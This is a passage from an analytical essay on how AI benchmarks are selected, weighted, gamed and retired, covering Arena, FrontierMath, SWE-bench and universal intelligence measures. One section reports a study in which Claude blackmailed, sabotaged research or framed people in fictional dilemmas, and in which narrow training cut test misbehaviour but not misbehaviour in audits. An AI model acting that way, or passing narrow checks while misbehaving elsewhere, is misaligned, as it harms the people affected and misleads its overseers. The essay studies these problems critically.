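A developer can choose among versions of its model instead of among benchmarks. The task stays the same, but the arithmetic is similar to that of picking the best five results.

The best-known case is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before releasing Llama 4. Google had 10 between January and March 2025, and no academic laboratory had any.

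To see how much luck could contribute, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points each way, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. With margins that size, publishing the better of two identical copies would add about 6 points on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, and nine models ranked between them.

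How much a company can gain by testing many versions is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. The versions' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first gain and 27 to produce the second. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that this spread was an arbitrary assumption. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which fades as users cast new votes.

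LMArena also denies favouring anyone. It says that any developer can test as many versions as the system has room for, that it published this policy in March 2024, and that big companies test more models because they make more. Neither side is neutral, since LMArena is defending its own product and several of the critics disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

LMArena seems right that luck can't explain a large and lasting advantage. But its estimate covers only luck, and companies test versions that really differ. New votes won't remove the advantage of a version that Arena users prefer. LMArena thinks this is how a benchmark should work, since it helps companies find their best models. That is true if Arena users like the same things as everyone else. If their tastes are unusual, private testing selects for those tastes, and the score goes up without a matching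 benefit to other users.

Singh and colleagues offer some evidence that models can specialise in this way. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The extra data gave only limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has just 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about the Arena itself.

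A developer can also test a different version of its model on each benchmark and report the scores as if they came from a single model. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" because the team used different models for different benchmarks.

Even without private testing, developers can gain an advantage by publicly submitting several copies of the same model. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses this strategy. If ten developers have equally good models and submit one each, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them submits five copies, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%. An extra copy also changes the comparisons that determine every other model's score, which could hurt the developer. Hays and colleagues prove that with enough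 models and votes, this effect is too small to cancel the benefit, provided the model has a real chance of winning but isn't certain to win. In simulations based on Arena data from January 2026, some models gained seven or more places from one extra copy.

One proposed remedy is to make each developer rank its own models. If a lower-ranked model outscores a higher-ranked one, the leaderboard lowers its score to match. A developer that submits two identical copies must therefore rank them without knowing which will be lucky, so the second copy gives it no advantage. This works against luck, but developers can still tune their models to voters' tastes.

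### Practising on tasks that resemble the tests

Developers also choose what their models train on. In reinforcement learning, an "environment" supplies tasks and a rule for scoring the model's attempts. Someone has to decide which environments to build, and published benchmarks are an obvious source of ideas.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, described how this happens in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025). He said developers didn't have to think hard about which data to use in pretraining, because they wanted all of it, but reinforcement learning forces them to choose. Researchers want good scores when they release a model, so they ask what training would help with the evaluations. Sutskever thinks they do this "inadvertently".

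Sutskever compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while another student practises for 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever argued that if models also generalise poorly from what they practise, this could explain why they did so well on tests while their effect on the economy lagged.

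Sutskever is well placed to know how AI companies work, but his account is testimony rather than measured evidence. He prefaced his remark about companies' environment teams with "from what I hear" and offered the explanation as a possibility. The economic puzzle could have other explanations, such as the time businesses need to reorganise around a new technology.

Other sources support parts of his account. In an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain describe environments as central to training leading models and cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in a year. That shows how much companies value environments, but not how many environments resemble benchmarks. A summary of a talk at the developer conference AI Engineer describes a public hub for sharing environments, where some contributors deliberately base theirs on benchmarks, adapting them for reinforcement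 learning with new data or examples.

Some gains also appear to be very narrow. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes MaxxBench, a test that makes small changes to the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar coding tasks. Agents' scores drop sharply on the changed versions. This looks more like item overfitting than task specialisation, because the changed problems are still the same kind of task.

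### A measured case from alignment training

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest experiment on training for a test. Anthropic tried to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where it could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

The model was first trained on dilemmas built like the ones in the test. About 10,000 examples in which the assistant behaved well reduced the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of them to about 1%. But this training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations.

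Kutasov and colleagues then trained the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. These were much less like the test, since the assistant had no tempting action to take. This training produced the same improvement on the test with about 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, and the model also did better on the audits. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and on stories about well-behaved AIs also generalized. In one experiment, it reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the material wasn't about blackmail.

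The same pattern appeared in released models. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and it almost never committed blackmail there. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

This is strong evidence that a gain on one task can fail to spread to closely related tasks. It is only partial evidence of task specialisation, which also requires something outside the suite to get worse. Kutasov and colleagues report that audit results failed to improve, not that they got worse. In Haupt and colleagues' model, the number in M that links the two tasks looks close to zero rather than negative. But a buyer who saw only the fall from 22% to 1% would have badly overestimated the improvement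 in Claude's general behaviour.

We also can't attribute the whole difference to breadth. Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution more closely, and without that step the misbehaviour rate on the test was 19%. So the quality of the examples mattered a lot, and a broad but carelessly written dataset would have helped little.

The experiment barely addresses how suites are selected. Kutasov and colleagues compared the test with audits and chose to publish the unflattering result, but another developer could run the same audits and report only the test results. The audits also consist of situations that somebody chose. As audits get better at exposing narrow training, developers have more reason to pick training methods that do well on them. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluations cover a limited set of failures and may miss others.

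### When a developer pays for the test

A company can influence a suite more directly by creating or funding one of its tasks. FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems from Epoch AI, became the standard example in early 2025. In December 2024, OpenAI presented its o3 model with a score of just over 25%, when other models scored below 2% (Fortune, 2025). Many of the mathematicians who had written for FrontierMath then learned that OpenAI had paid for the problems.

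Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI was still finalising as a private check. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly, which it received just before the o3 announcement. Epoch AI accepted that it should have been more open with its contributors.

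Most of the criticism was about whether OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, wrote in a discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them. There is no public evidence that it broke the agreement, but a verbal promise is weak protection for such an important test.

Even if OpenAI never trained on any of the problems, it helped make research-level mathematics one of the abilities on which people compared leading models. Checking the 50 private solutions can't show whether that was a good choice. It may well have been, since existing mathematics tests were becoming too easy. But OpenAI could commission a test in an area where it expected to do well, and most of its smaller rivals could not afford to.

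*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a more transparent case because OpenAI put its own name on the test. The researchers took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then chose from each the five or so mainly digital occupations that pay the most in total wages. An occupation counted as digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by factors such as importance, can be done on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work.

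These rules give no weight to manual work. The test also leaves out tasks that need confidential personal data, specialised company software or conversations with other people, and it specifies exactly what the model should produce. Patwardhan and colleagues disclose these limits and say they plan to broaden the test. They had good practical reasons for the restrictions, but the remaining tasks also happen to be those that a company selling AI to offices would most like customers to think about.

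OpenAI either didn't try to rig the test in favour of its own models or didn't succeed. Experts compared the results without being told who had produced them, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first, matching or beating the human professional's work in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5 was more accurate, but Claude did better on layout and formatting.

OpenAI's loss to Anthropic on GDPval doesn't rule out an influence on the choice of tasks, because a test of office work can help every company that sells AI for offices. That influence can also spread beyond the company that wrote the test. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) lists GDPval among the benchmarks on Artificial Analysis's independent leaderboard in July 2026. Artificial Analysis ran the tests itself, but OpenAI had chosen the sectors and occupations. Those choices stopped counting toward the index in October, when Artificial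 Analysis dropped its version of GDPval.

### Tests that everyone expects

Once a test becomes standard, it can stay standard without its makers' help. Peer reviewers ask how a new method compares with existing ones, and the easiest way to answer is to run the new method on the same datasets. A researcher who thinks another task matters more can add it, but may still have to do well on the usual ones to get the paper published.

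Forecasting research shows how a dataset can enter the standard set in this way. Roque and colleagues note that the creators of the Informer model released a group of datasets, ETT, with their paper. Later models, such as NHITS and TiDE, also used ETT, alongside the familiar electricity and traffic datasets. Informer's creators had therefore helped choose the tasks on which others would judge rival models. Releasing ETT may have been entirely useful, since researchers needed data for long-range forecasting. It also isn't clear how much reviewers contributed to its adoption, because researchers have their own reasons to copy earlier experiments.

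Reviewers can reduce cherry-picking by asking for the usual tests, because an author who has to report four fixed datasets can't search for the four that give the best results. But everyone then optimises for the same four, and whoever got a dataset onto the list has a lasting influence. To prevent both problems, reviewers could ask authors to justify their choice of tasks, but that takes more work than checking that the usual results are there.

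### Is this influence a bad thing?

Developers often know better than anyone which abilities their models lack, because they see failed requests and complaints that outsiders don't. They can also afford to turn these into good tests. For example, Anthropic's narrow blackmail test exposed a weakness in Claude 4 and led to broader safety training. Kutasov and colleagues traced the weakness to earlier safety training that consisted mostly of ordinary chat and included almost no cases where the model could act by itself.

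A target can also direct useful work after people start optimising for it. The blogger shash42, in *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, argues that a benchmark measures the simplest way to raise its score, and recommends asking what a model trained to score 90% still couldn't do. One example is PostTrainBench, which gives an AI agent ten hours on one chip to improve a small language model. It is supposed to measure progress towards AI that improves itself, but the top agents mostly trained the small model on answers from a stronger one. That shortcut is no use to someone trying to build the strongest model. shash42 still thinks hard benchmarks can guide a field if their designers find such shortcuts early.

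So a developer's influence over a suite isn't evidence of distortion by itself. In the example of the 20 imaginary benchmarks, if a developer reported its best five after seeing the results, its system should trail the other by an average of about 0.4 standard deviations on the remaining 15, whereas the two should be about equal there if it chose the five in advance because they mattered most. An outsider who ran all 20 could look for this pattern across many announcements. A single announcement would be too noisy, and systems built for a particular purpose could show the same pattern for good reasons, so it would help if developers published their benchmark lists before they had any scores.

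Similar comparisons could test the other routes. If companies write tests that suit their own models, those models should do better on them than their results elsewhere predict. Claude's win on OpenAI's GDPval is one result against this. To find out whether training environments borrow too much from evaluations, researchers would need to know when developers built the environments and how the models did on whole tasks that the developers hadn't seen.

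Existing collections of scores may not be enough for these comparisons. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates models' capability from their scores on many benchmarks, focused on models that developers had not heavily optimised for one benchmark. It left out the many specialised agents for the coding test SWE-bench Verified, partly because heavily optimised models could get unrepresentative estimates. That makes sense for estimating capability, but anyone who reused the data to study the effects of tuning would be missing the systems most likely to show them.

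## What changes when a task is retired?

If the organisers of the three-task suite drop chess, X goes from 1.7 points ahead of Y to 12.5 points behind, although neither system has changed. Retiring a task redistributes weight just as adding one does. It tends to cause less argument because it looks like routine maintenance, such as removing a task that was too easy, had faulty questions, or had answers that models had already seen.

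*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) lists seven grounds for retirement: saturation, leaked answers, unbalanced data, labelling errors, obsolete tasks, outdated assumptions, and changes in what a task or its labels mean. Each calls for a different judgement. The paper sets no thresholds and compares the list to case law, which grows by precedent.

When models saturate a task, someone has to judge whether they have mastered the ability or only this test of it, and the scores alone can't settle that. When a task has faulty questions, the decision depends on how many there are and whether anyone can repair them. San Joaquin and colleagues cite a review of MMLU that found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analysed but in only 6.49% of questions overall. That is a reason to fix or drop the virology questions rather than all of MMLU. A leak doesn't show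 that the task itself is flawed, so fresh questions may be enough.

Obsolescence is the hardest to judge, because it depends on what people want. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, gives making words from a bag of letters the same weight as causal reasoning. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that the word-making task may be obsolete for developing reasoning models. That seems right, but it can't be established from a score, so someone has to argue that the ability isn't worth much. A designer who can point to saturation can retire the task without making that argument.

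### What counts as saturated

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text-based benchmarks for language models. They call a benchmark saturated when its leading models score near the ceiling and chance could explain the gaps between them. To measure this, they take the best score s₁, the fifth-best score s₅ and the number of questions n:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

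SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

SE estimates how much the gap between the two models could vary by chance. S is 1 when they tie and approaches 0 as the gap grows.

Akhtar and colleagues divide the variance by √n, where a textbook standard error would divide it by n, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't look unsaturated just because of their size. Suppose the best model scores 92% on 10,000 questions and the fifth scores 90%. The index is 0.78, above their 0.7 threshold for high saturation. With n in place of √n, it would be almost zero.

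By their measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks are highly saturated. When they used n instead, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. So we can be fairly confident about which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but much less confident that nearly half are highly saturated.

The formula also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so five models stuck at 30% would count as saturated even though the task is far from solved. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish from saturation in practice. The difference matters when deciding which tasks to retire, because a stagnant task may be the one worth working on.

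Of the benchmarks over five years old, 55% were saturated, compared with 43% of those from the past two years. The trend wasn't statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation once the study controlled for other properties. The other was the number of questions, but that link is partly built into the saturation index, because more questions make the standard error smaller.

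Expert-curated benchmarks held up better than crowdsourced ones of similar age. The puzzle test ARC-AGI is one durable example. But durability can end quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on a later version, ARC-AGI-3.

Keeping the test data private made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if privacy halved the risk of saturation, two or more of the four would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, so the study can't rule out a substantial benefit.

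### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model solves one if its code passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI created it in 2024 by filtering faulty problems out of an older benchmark, and its scores became a standard part of model announcements. OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* on 23 February 2026 to explain why it had stopped reporting these scores.

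OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that weren't in the task description, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that weren't part of the task.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, not to all 500 in the benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the total, and the other 362 weren't audited. But 82 problems are enough to matter when comparing the top scores. If all of them were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most about 84%, roughly three points above the existing record of 80.9%.

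OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems, and all three recalled parts of some tasks or their official fixes, occasionally word for word. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. This is convincing evidence that some tasks had leaked to the models, but it doesn't show how much the leak raised any model's score, because OpenAI gives examples of recall without a count.

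OpenAI made this decision alone, and it stood to gain from dropping a leaderboard that a rival led. Clauday's *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified* attributes the 80.9% score to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. But OpenAI's evidence also implicated its own model, and anyone could look up the faulty tests it described. The timing alone is weak evidence of a motive.

Clauday also reports that Opus scored only 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, the replacement that OpenAI recommended. The lower score doesn't show that half of Opus's apparent skill was leakage, as Clauday concludes, because SWE-bench Pro's tasks are meant to be longer and more realistic. Even a model that hadn't benefited from leakage should score lower on it.

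One developer's withdrawal doesn't retire a benchmark for everyone else. Four days before the withdrawal, the official SWE-bench leaderboard had added new results for current models (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still hosts it, and mentions an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the problems contained errors.

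OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-bench Pro lasted four and a half months. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* criticised it the day after OpenAI made it, and an outside audit described in the same discussion found 15% to 24% of the cases unsolvable. OpenAI retracted the recommendation on 8 July (the date is from Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic*, 2026) and this time named no replacement. By then the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions for one task called for a single space, but the hidden test expected two.

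The later audit also exposes a weakness in the earlier one. OpenAI began the earlier audit with problems that o3 failed, so it could find tests that were too strict but not tests that were too lenient. An audit limited to failures will therefore mostly find reasons to raise scores. When engineers reviewed suspect tasks in SWE-bench Pro, they judged lenient tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark.

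### FrontierMath Tier 4

Epoch AI took a gentler approach with Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. In June 2026 it corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43, two of them public, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated in September, just after GPT-6 Astra solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). The best score at the tier's launch in July 2025 was about 5%.

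Epoch AI's criterion was that at least one model had solved each problem at least once. OpenAI also announced that Astra "saturates" the tier, but it was referring to Astra's own score of 98%, which corresponds to solving 40 of the 41 private problems.

The case is less clear under the definition that Akhtar and colleagues use, which differs from both of these. Claude Fable 5 had scored 90.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 83.0%, so the test still distinguished between strong models, and someone choosing between those two could still learn something from their scores. A better reason to move on is that Astra had only one problem left to solve, so Tier 4 can't measure improvement in later models.

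OpenAI, which had funded FrontierMath, benefited most from the timing. It could say that its model had beaten a famous test, while a rival that matched the score a month later would have had much less to announce. But there is no sign that Epoch AI arranged the timing to help OpenAI. A solved problem triggered the declaration, and Epoch AI still listed Tier 4 in November. It had also announced a harder benchmark on 1 September, on which Astra's lead was tiny in absolute terms.

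Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 problems that mathematicians hadn't solved as of August. Astra solved two (3%), and the other four models solved none. The new test also rewards different work from Tier 4, where a model can pass a problem by computing the right answer. Here it has to write a complete proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

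The mathematician Thomas Bloom picked the problems, a selection Epoch AI calls "highly subjective". Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge in *FrontierMath Erdős* that it reflects his interests. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers where no two pairs have the same sum, and a single insight might conceivably settle all seven. Another three are versions of one question about colouring the plane, one for each possible answer, so proving one would settle the other two. Developers who follow Epoch AI from Tier 4 to the new test now have more reason to work on formal proofs and Sidon sets, though nobody had to decide that these matter more than the algebraic geometry in Tier 4.

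### When discrimination replaces importance

There is a good argument for dropping solved tasks. If two systems have the same score on task i, then wᵢ(zᵢ(x) − zᵢ(y)) = 0, and the task contributes nothing to the gap between them. Removing it and scaling up the other weights widens the gaps between systems but doesn't change their order at the time of retirement.

This becomes a problem when it is the general rule for what a suite contains, because designers then choose tasks for discrimination, meaning how well they separate current systems, rather than for importance.

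Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, turns the rule into a formula. Hudson works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia and combines 452 public benchmarks into ratings for different kinds of banking work. Each benchmark's weight is

weight = discrimination × coverage × recency

Discrimination is the spread of scores among the past year's ten best models on that benchmark. Coverage is the share of the past year's models that have a score on it, and recency is higher when the newest models have scores. All three run from 0 to 1. A benchmark with 0.9 for discrimination, 0.2 for coverage and 0.3 for recency gets a weight of 0.054, so it hardly counts even though it separates models well. Once all the models have solved a benchmark, its weight falls towards zero without anyone having to retire it.

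This saves a lot of work and suits a bank that wants a shortlist of models. But none of the three factors measures how much the bank needs the ability being tested. Hudson accounts for importance only when assigning benchmarks to kinds of work and combining those into business areas. Hudson concedes that a niche compliance test would get little weight if few developers reported it, however relevant it was. Developers also influence the weights through coverage and recency, since a benchmark loses weight when they stop publishing scores on it.

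Artificial Analysis used a similar filter when it dropped 30 of the 70 physics questions in its index because seven models had always solved them. That makes sense for ranking those seven, but it changes what the score means. A model that solves the 30 easy questions and 10 of the others gets 57% on the full test and 25% on the remaining 40. If a later model could no longer solve the easy questions, its score on the remaining 40 would not show it.

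Selecting for discrimination can also keep a task that should be retired. SPEC, the consortium behind the standard processor benchmarks, published a suite in 1989 that combined ten programs using a geometric mean. One of them, matrix300, did almost nothing but multiply matrices. Compiler writers found a way to rearrange the multiplication to make better use of fast memory, and its scores rose sharply while most of the other programs' scores barely changed. A tenfold speed-up on one program in ten raises the geometric mean by 26%, far more than a typical customer would have noticed. SPEC left matrix300 out of its 1992 suite, but Hudson's discrimination factor would have favored keeping it, because for a while it sharply separated machines with the new compilers from those without.

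### A safety check that everyone passes

The opposite mistake may be worse. Suppose an index averages ten equally weighted tasks, and one is a safety check that every system passes 99% of the time. The designers drop it because it doesn't distinguish between systems. The next system passes the check only 90% of the time, so it fails ten times as often, but the index doesn't reflect the change.

Keeping the check in the average would have helped little. The fall from 99% to 90% would lower the new system's average by 0.9 points, and a gain of one point on each of the other nine tasks would offset it.

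Hudson's formula doesn't reliably solve this. The scores spread out again when one system does badly, but the formula uses only the ten best models on each benchmark. If one model falls to 90% while ten other recent models still pass 99% of the time, the one that fell isn't counted, and the check's discrimination stays at zero. If developers have stopped running the check, there is no low score to notice.

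A better remedy comes from software engineering, where programmers keep the tests for bugs they have already fixed and rerun them after every change. The maintainers of a suite could do the same with solved tasks, leaving them out of the average but requiring every new system to stay above a fixed standard on each one.

A check needs relatively few cases to detect a large decline. Suppose it has 100 cases and raises an alarm at five failures. A system that still passes 99% of the time would set it off about once in 300 runs, and a system that had fallen to 90% would go undetected about once in 40. But the check would need about 1,200 cases to catch a rise in failures from 1% to 2% nearly nine times in ten, with a false alarm at most once in twenty runs. At that false alarm rate, a suite of 200 solved tasks could set off up to ten alarms at every release with nothing wrong.

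Leaked tasks are a poor way to detect lost abilities, because a model can remember an answer after losing the ability to work it out. But a failure on a leaked task is still evidence of a decline. The solutions to Epoch AI's Erdős problems will eventually end up in training data, and Epoch AI points out that if a later model can't solve a problem that an earlier one solved, it is presumably weaker at mathematics.

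### Repairing tasks instead of dropping them

Someone also has to keep old tasks in working order, which is hard. The makers of Terminal-Bench, the test of work in a computer terminal, reviewed version 2.0 extensively before release, but users filed more than 50 defect reports within months. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found problems in 28 of its 89 tasks and repaired them in version 2.1.

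In 57% of the faulty tasks, the instructions and the grading disagreed. One grader required the agent to leave a database file unchanged to the last byte, which the instructions hadn't mentioned. In 43%, something outside the task had changed since its release, such as a software package or a website. This is a particular problem for anyone who keeps solved tasks to detect when a model gets worse, because a model can start failing them without having got worse. In 29%, the computing environment was at fault, mostly because the limits on time, memory or processing power were too tight. Some tasks had more than one fault.

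AI agents did much of the searching. They gathered user reports and records of past attempts, proposed a diagnosis and a repair, and reran the task's known solution to see whether it still worked. A human maintainer then approved or rejected the change. About 57% of the tasks the agents flagged were eventually repaired, and the agents flagged 71% of the 28 tasks that were repaired. Even these figures may overstate the agents' accuracy, since the agents had helped find the 28.

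The repairs changed scores more than rankings. Across 19 combinations of model and software, the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.958. A system that scored 50% on the old version would typically score about 54% on the new one, so a four-point lead isn't evidence of a better system if the two scores come from different versions. San Joaquin and colleagues recommend stating the version number whenever a benchmark is mentioned, which would at least make the mismatch visible.

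The gains were also uneven. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, gained over seven points more than the general trend predicted and climbed three places, while the two weakest systems lost accuracy. Buchanan and colleagues point out that 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard. Making a hard task solvable helps only systems good enough to solve it.

Time limits also affect the comparison. Under the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored 20 points higher with one set of supporting software than with another, but given more time it scored about the same with both. A maintainer who sets the limit is therefore deciding how much speed should count. Buchanan and colleagues raised limits only where the known solution or the grader was close to the limit, and aimed to allow at least one and a half times what each needed. When a repair made a task easier or harder, they recorded the change and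 didn't adjust the task to restore its old pass rate.

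## Can a formula choose the tasks and weights instead?

Maintaining a suite takes many judgements, and researchers have proposed several formulas to replace some of them. Most of these formulas do remove one kind of arbitrary choice. But none of them can determine which tasks matter, so the designer still has to use judgement elsewhere, often where fewer people would think to look for it.

### Counting every possible task

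Nobody can accuse a designer of leaving a task out if the suite contains all of them. Legg and Hutter's universal score, which they set out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), takes this idea as far as it will go:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the system, and the sum runs over every environment μ. An environment is anything that responds to a system's actions with observations and rewards, as long as a computer could simulate it and the total reward never exceeds 1. Chess against a particular opponent can be an environment, and so can a game of guessing how many of two tossed coins will come up heads. V(π, μ) is the system's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

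The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, so the measure is a weighted sum. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats it as one of a large family of measures that differ only in their weights. There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter couldn't weight them all equally. They relied on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, and halved an environment's weight for each extra bit of description.

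*Universal Intelligence* illustrates the result with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which scores lower than a very basic program that records which actions have earned rewards and usually repeats the best one. The basic program scores higher because it can pick up simple patterns almost anywhere, while Deep Blue can only play chess.

That seems right if the aim is to measure generality, but the penalty for complexity is enormous. Suppose the shortest program for chess is 1,500 bits longer than the one for noughts and crosses. Noughts and crosses then gets 2^1500 times as much weight as chess, a number with 452 digits. Someone who wants a good translator has no reason to accept weights like these. Occam's razor makes sense for a system that knows nothing about its environment, but developers know a lot about where people will use their systems.

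The measure also gives no credit for using less computation. *Universal Intelligence* defends this by pointing out that we wouldn't call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. This is a fair point about the word "intelligence", but a buyer who pays for the computation might still want efficiency to count.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find K(μ) for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness say that the measure itself is only a theoretical definition and isn't suited to evaluating real systems directly. A practical version could generate programs at random and test systems in the environments they describe. Nobody would pick the environments by hand, but someone would still have to choose the programming language, the number of programs and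 how long each one may run.

### The choice of reference machine

The language matters because the same environment can have a short program in one language and a long one in another. In the theory, an idealised computer called the reference machine serves as the language. Switching to another machine changes each K(μ) by no more than a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. A 10-bit change hardly matters when measuring the complexity of a long file, but in K(μ) it changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. If the program for chess became 10 bits shorter and the one for translation 10 bits longer, the weight of chess relative to translation would increase by a factor of about a million.

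*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how badly this can go wrong, using the example of AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score if it uses the same machine as the test. In the environment the paper describes, an agent whose first action is the one AIXI would take never gets any reward, while an agent that takes any other first action gets the maximum reward forever.

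Suppose a new reference machine gives this trap 99.9% of the weight and shares the remaining 0.1% among all environments in the old proportions. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent whose first action differs from AIXI's scores at least 0.999. Every other environment's weight falls by a factor of about a thousand, as if its shortest program had grown by ten bits.

Leike and Hutter also prove that for any behaviour a computer can carry out, even doing nothing, there is a machine that gives it almost the highest possible score. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

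A defender of the formula could reply that nobody would choose such a machine in good faith, and Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in two of their main proofs are unnatural. *Universal Intelligence* had already acknowledged that rankings can change with the machine. It suggested using a simple one and predicted that the choice would make little difference to highly intelligent systems.

It is hard to say which machines are natural. Markus Müller tried to determine this from the machines alone, weighting each one by how easily the others could simulate it, but the calculation has no stable solution. A designer could instead require a short translation to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard machine.

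I think a weaker defence works, though.

If organisers fix a simple, existing language as the reference machine before anyone submits a system, they will find it hard to favour a particular developer, and certainly harder than if they picked nine tasks by hand. But nobody can compute the resulting universal score, and few people could look at a reference machine and see what it favours. A suite of nine named tasks is easy to use and inspect, but its scores depend on which tasks someone picked.

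### Letting a game set the weights

Balduzzi and colleagues start from ordinary tasks and calculate the weights from the scores. Their method, Nash averaging, uses a game in which one player chooses a system, or a mixture of systems, to get a high score, and the other chooses a task, or a mixture of tasks, to keep that score low. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by switching to another mixture. The task player's mixture at equilibrium gives the weights, and a system's Nash average is its weighted average score. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly.

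For X and Y on the original three tasks, the task player puts 6/7 of the weight on coding, 1/7 on translation and none on chess. With these weights, both systems average 57.1. The table shows the effect of adding a fourth task.

| Suite | Plain average, X and Y | Nash average, X and Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, translation, coding | 63.3 and 61.7 | 57.1 and 57.1 |
| With summarising | 60 and 62.5 | 57.1 and 57.1 |
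| With the second board game | 69.5 and 60.75 | 57.1 and 57.1 |
| With a very hard task (X scores 20, Y scores 10) | 52.5 and 48.75 | 20 and 10 |

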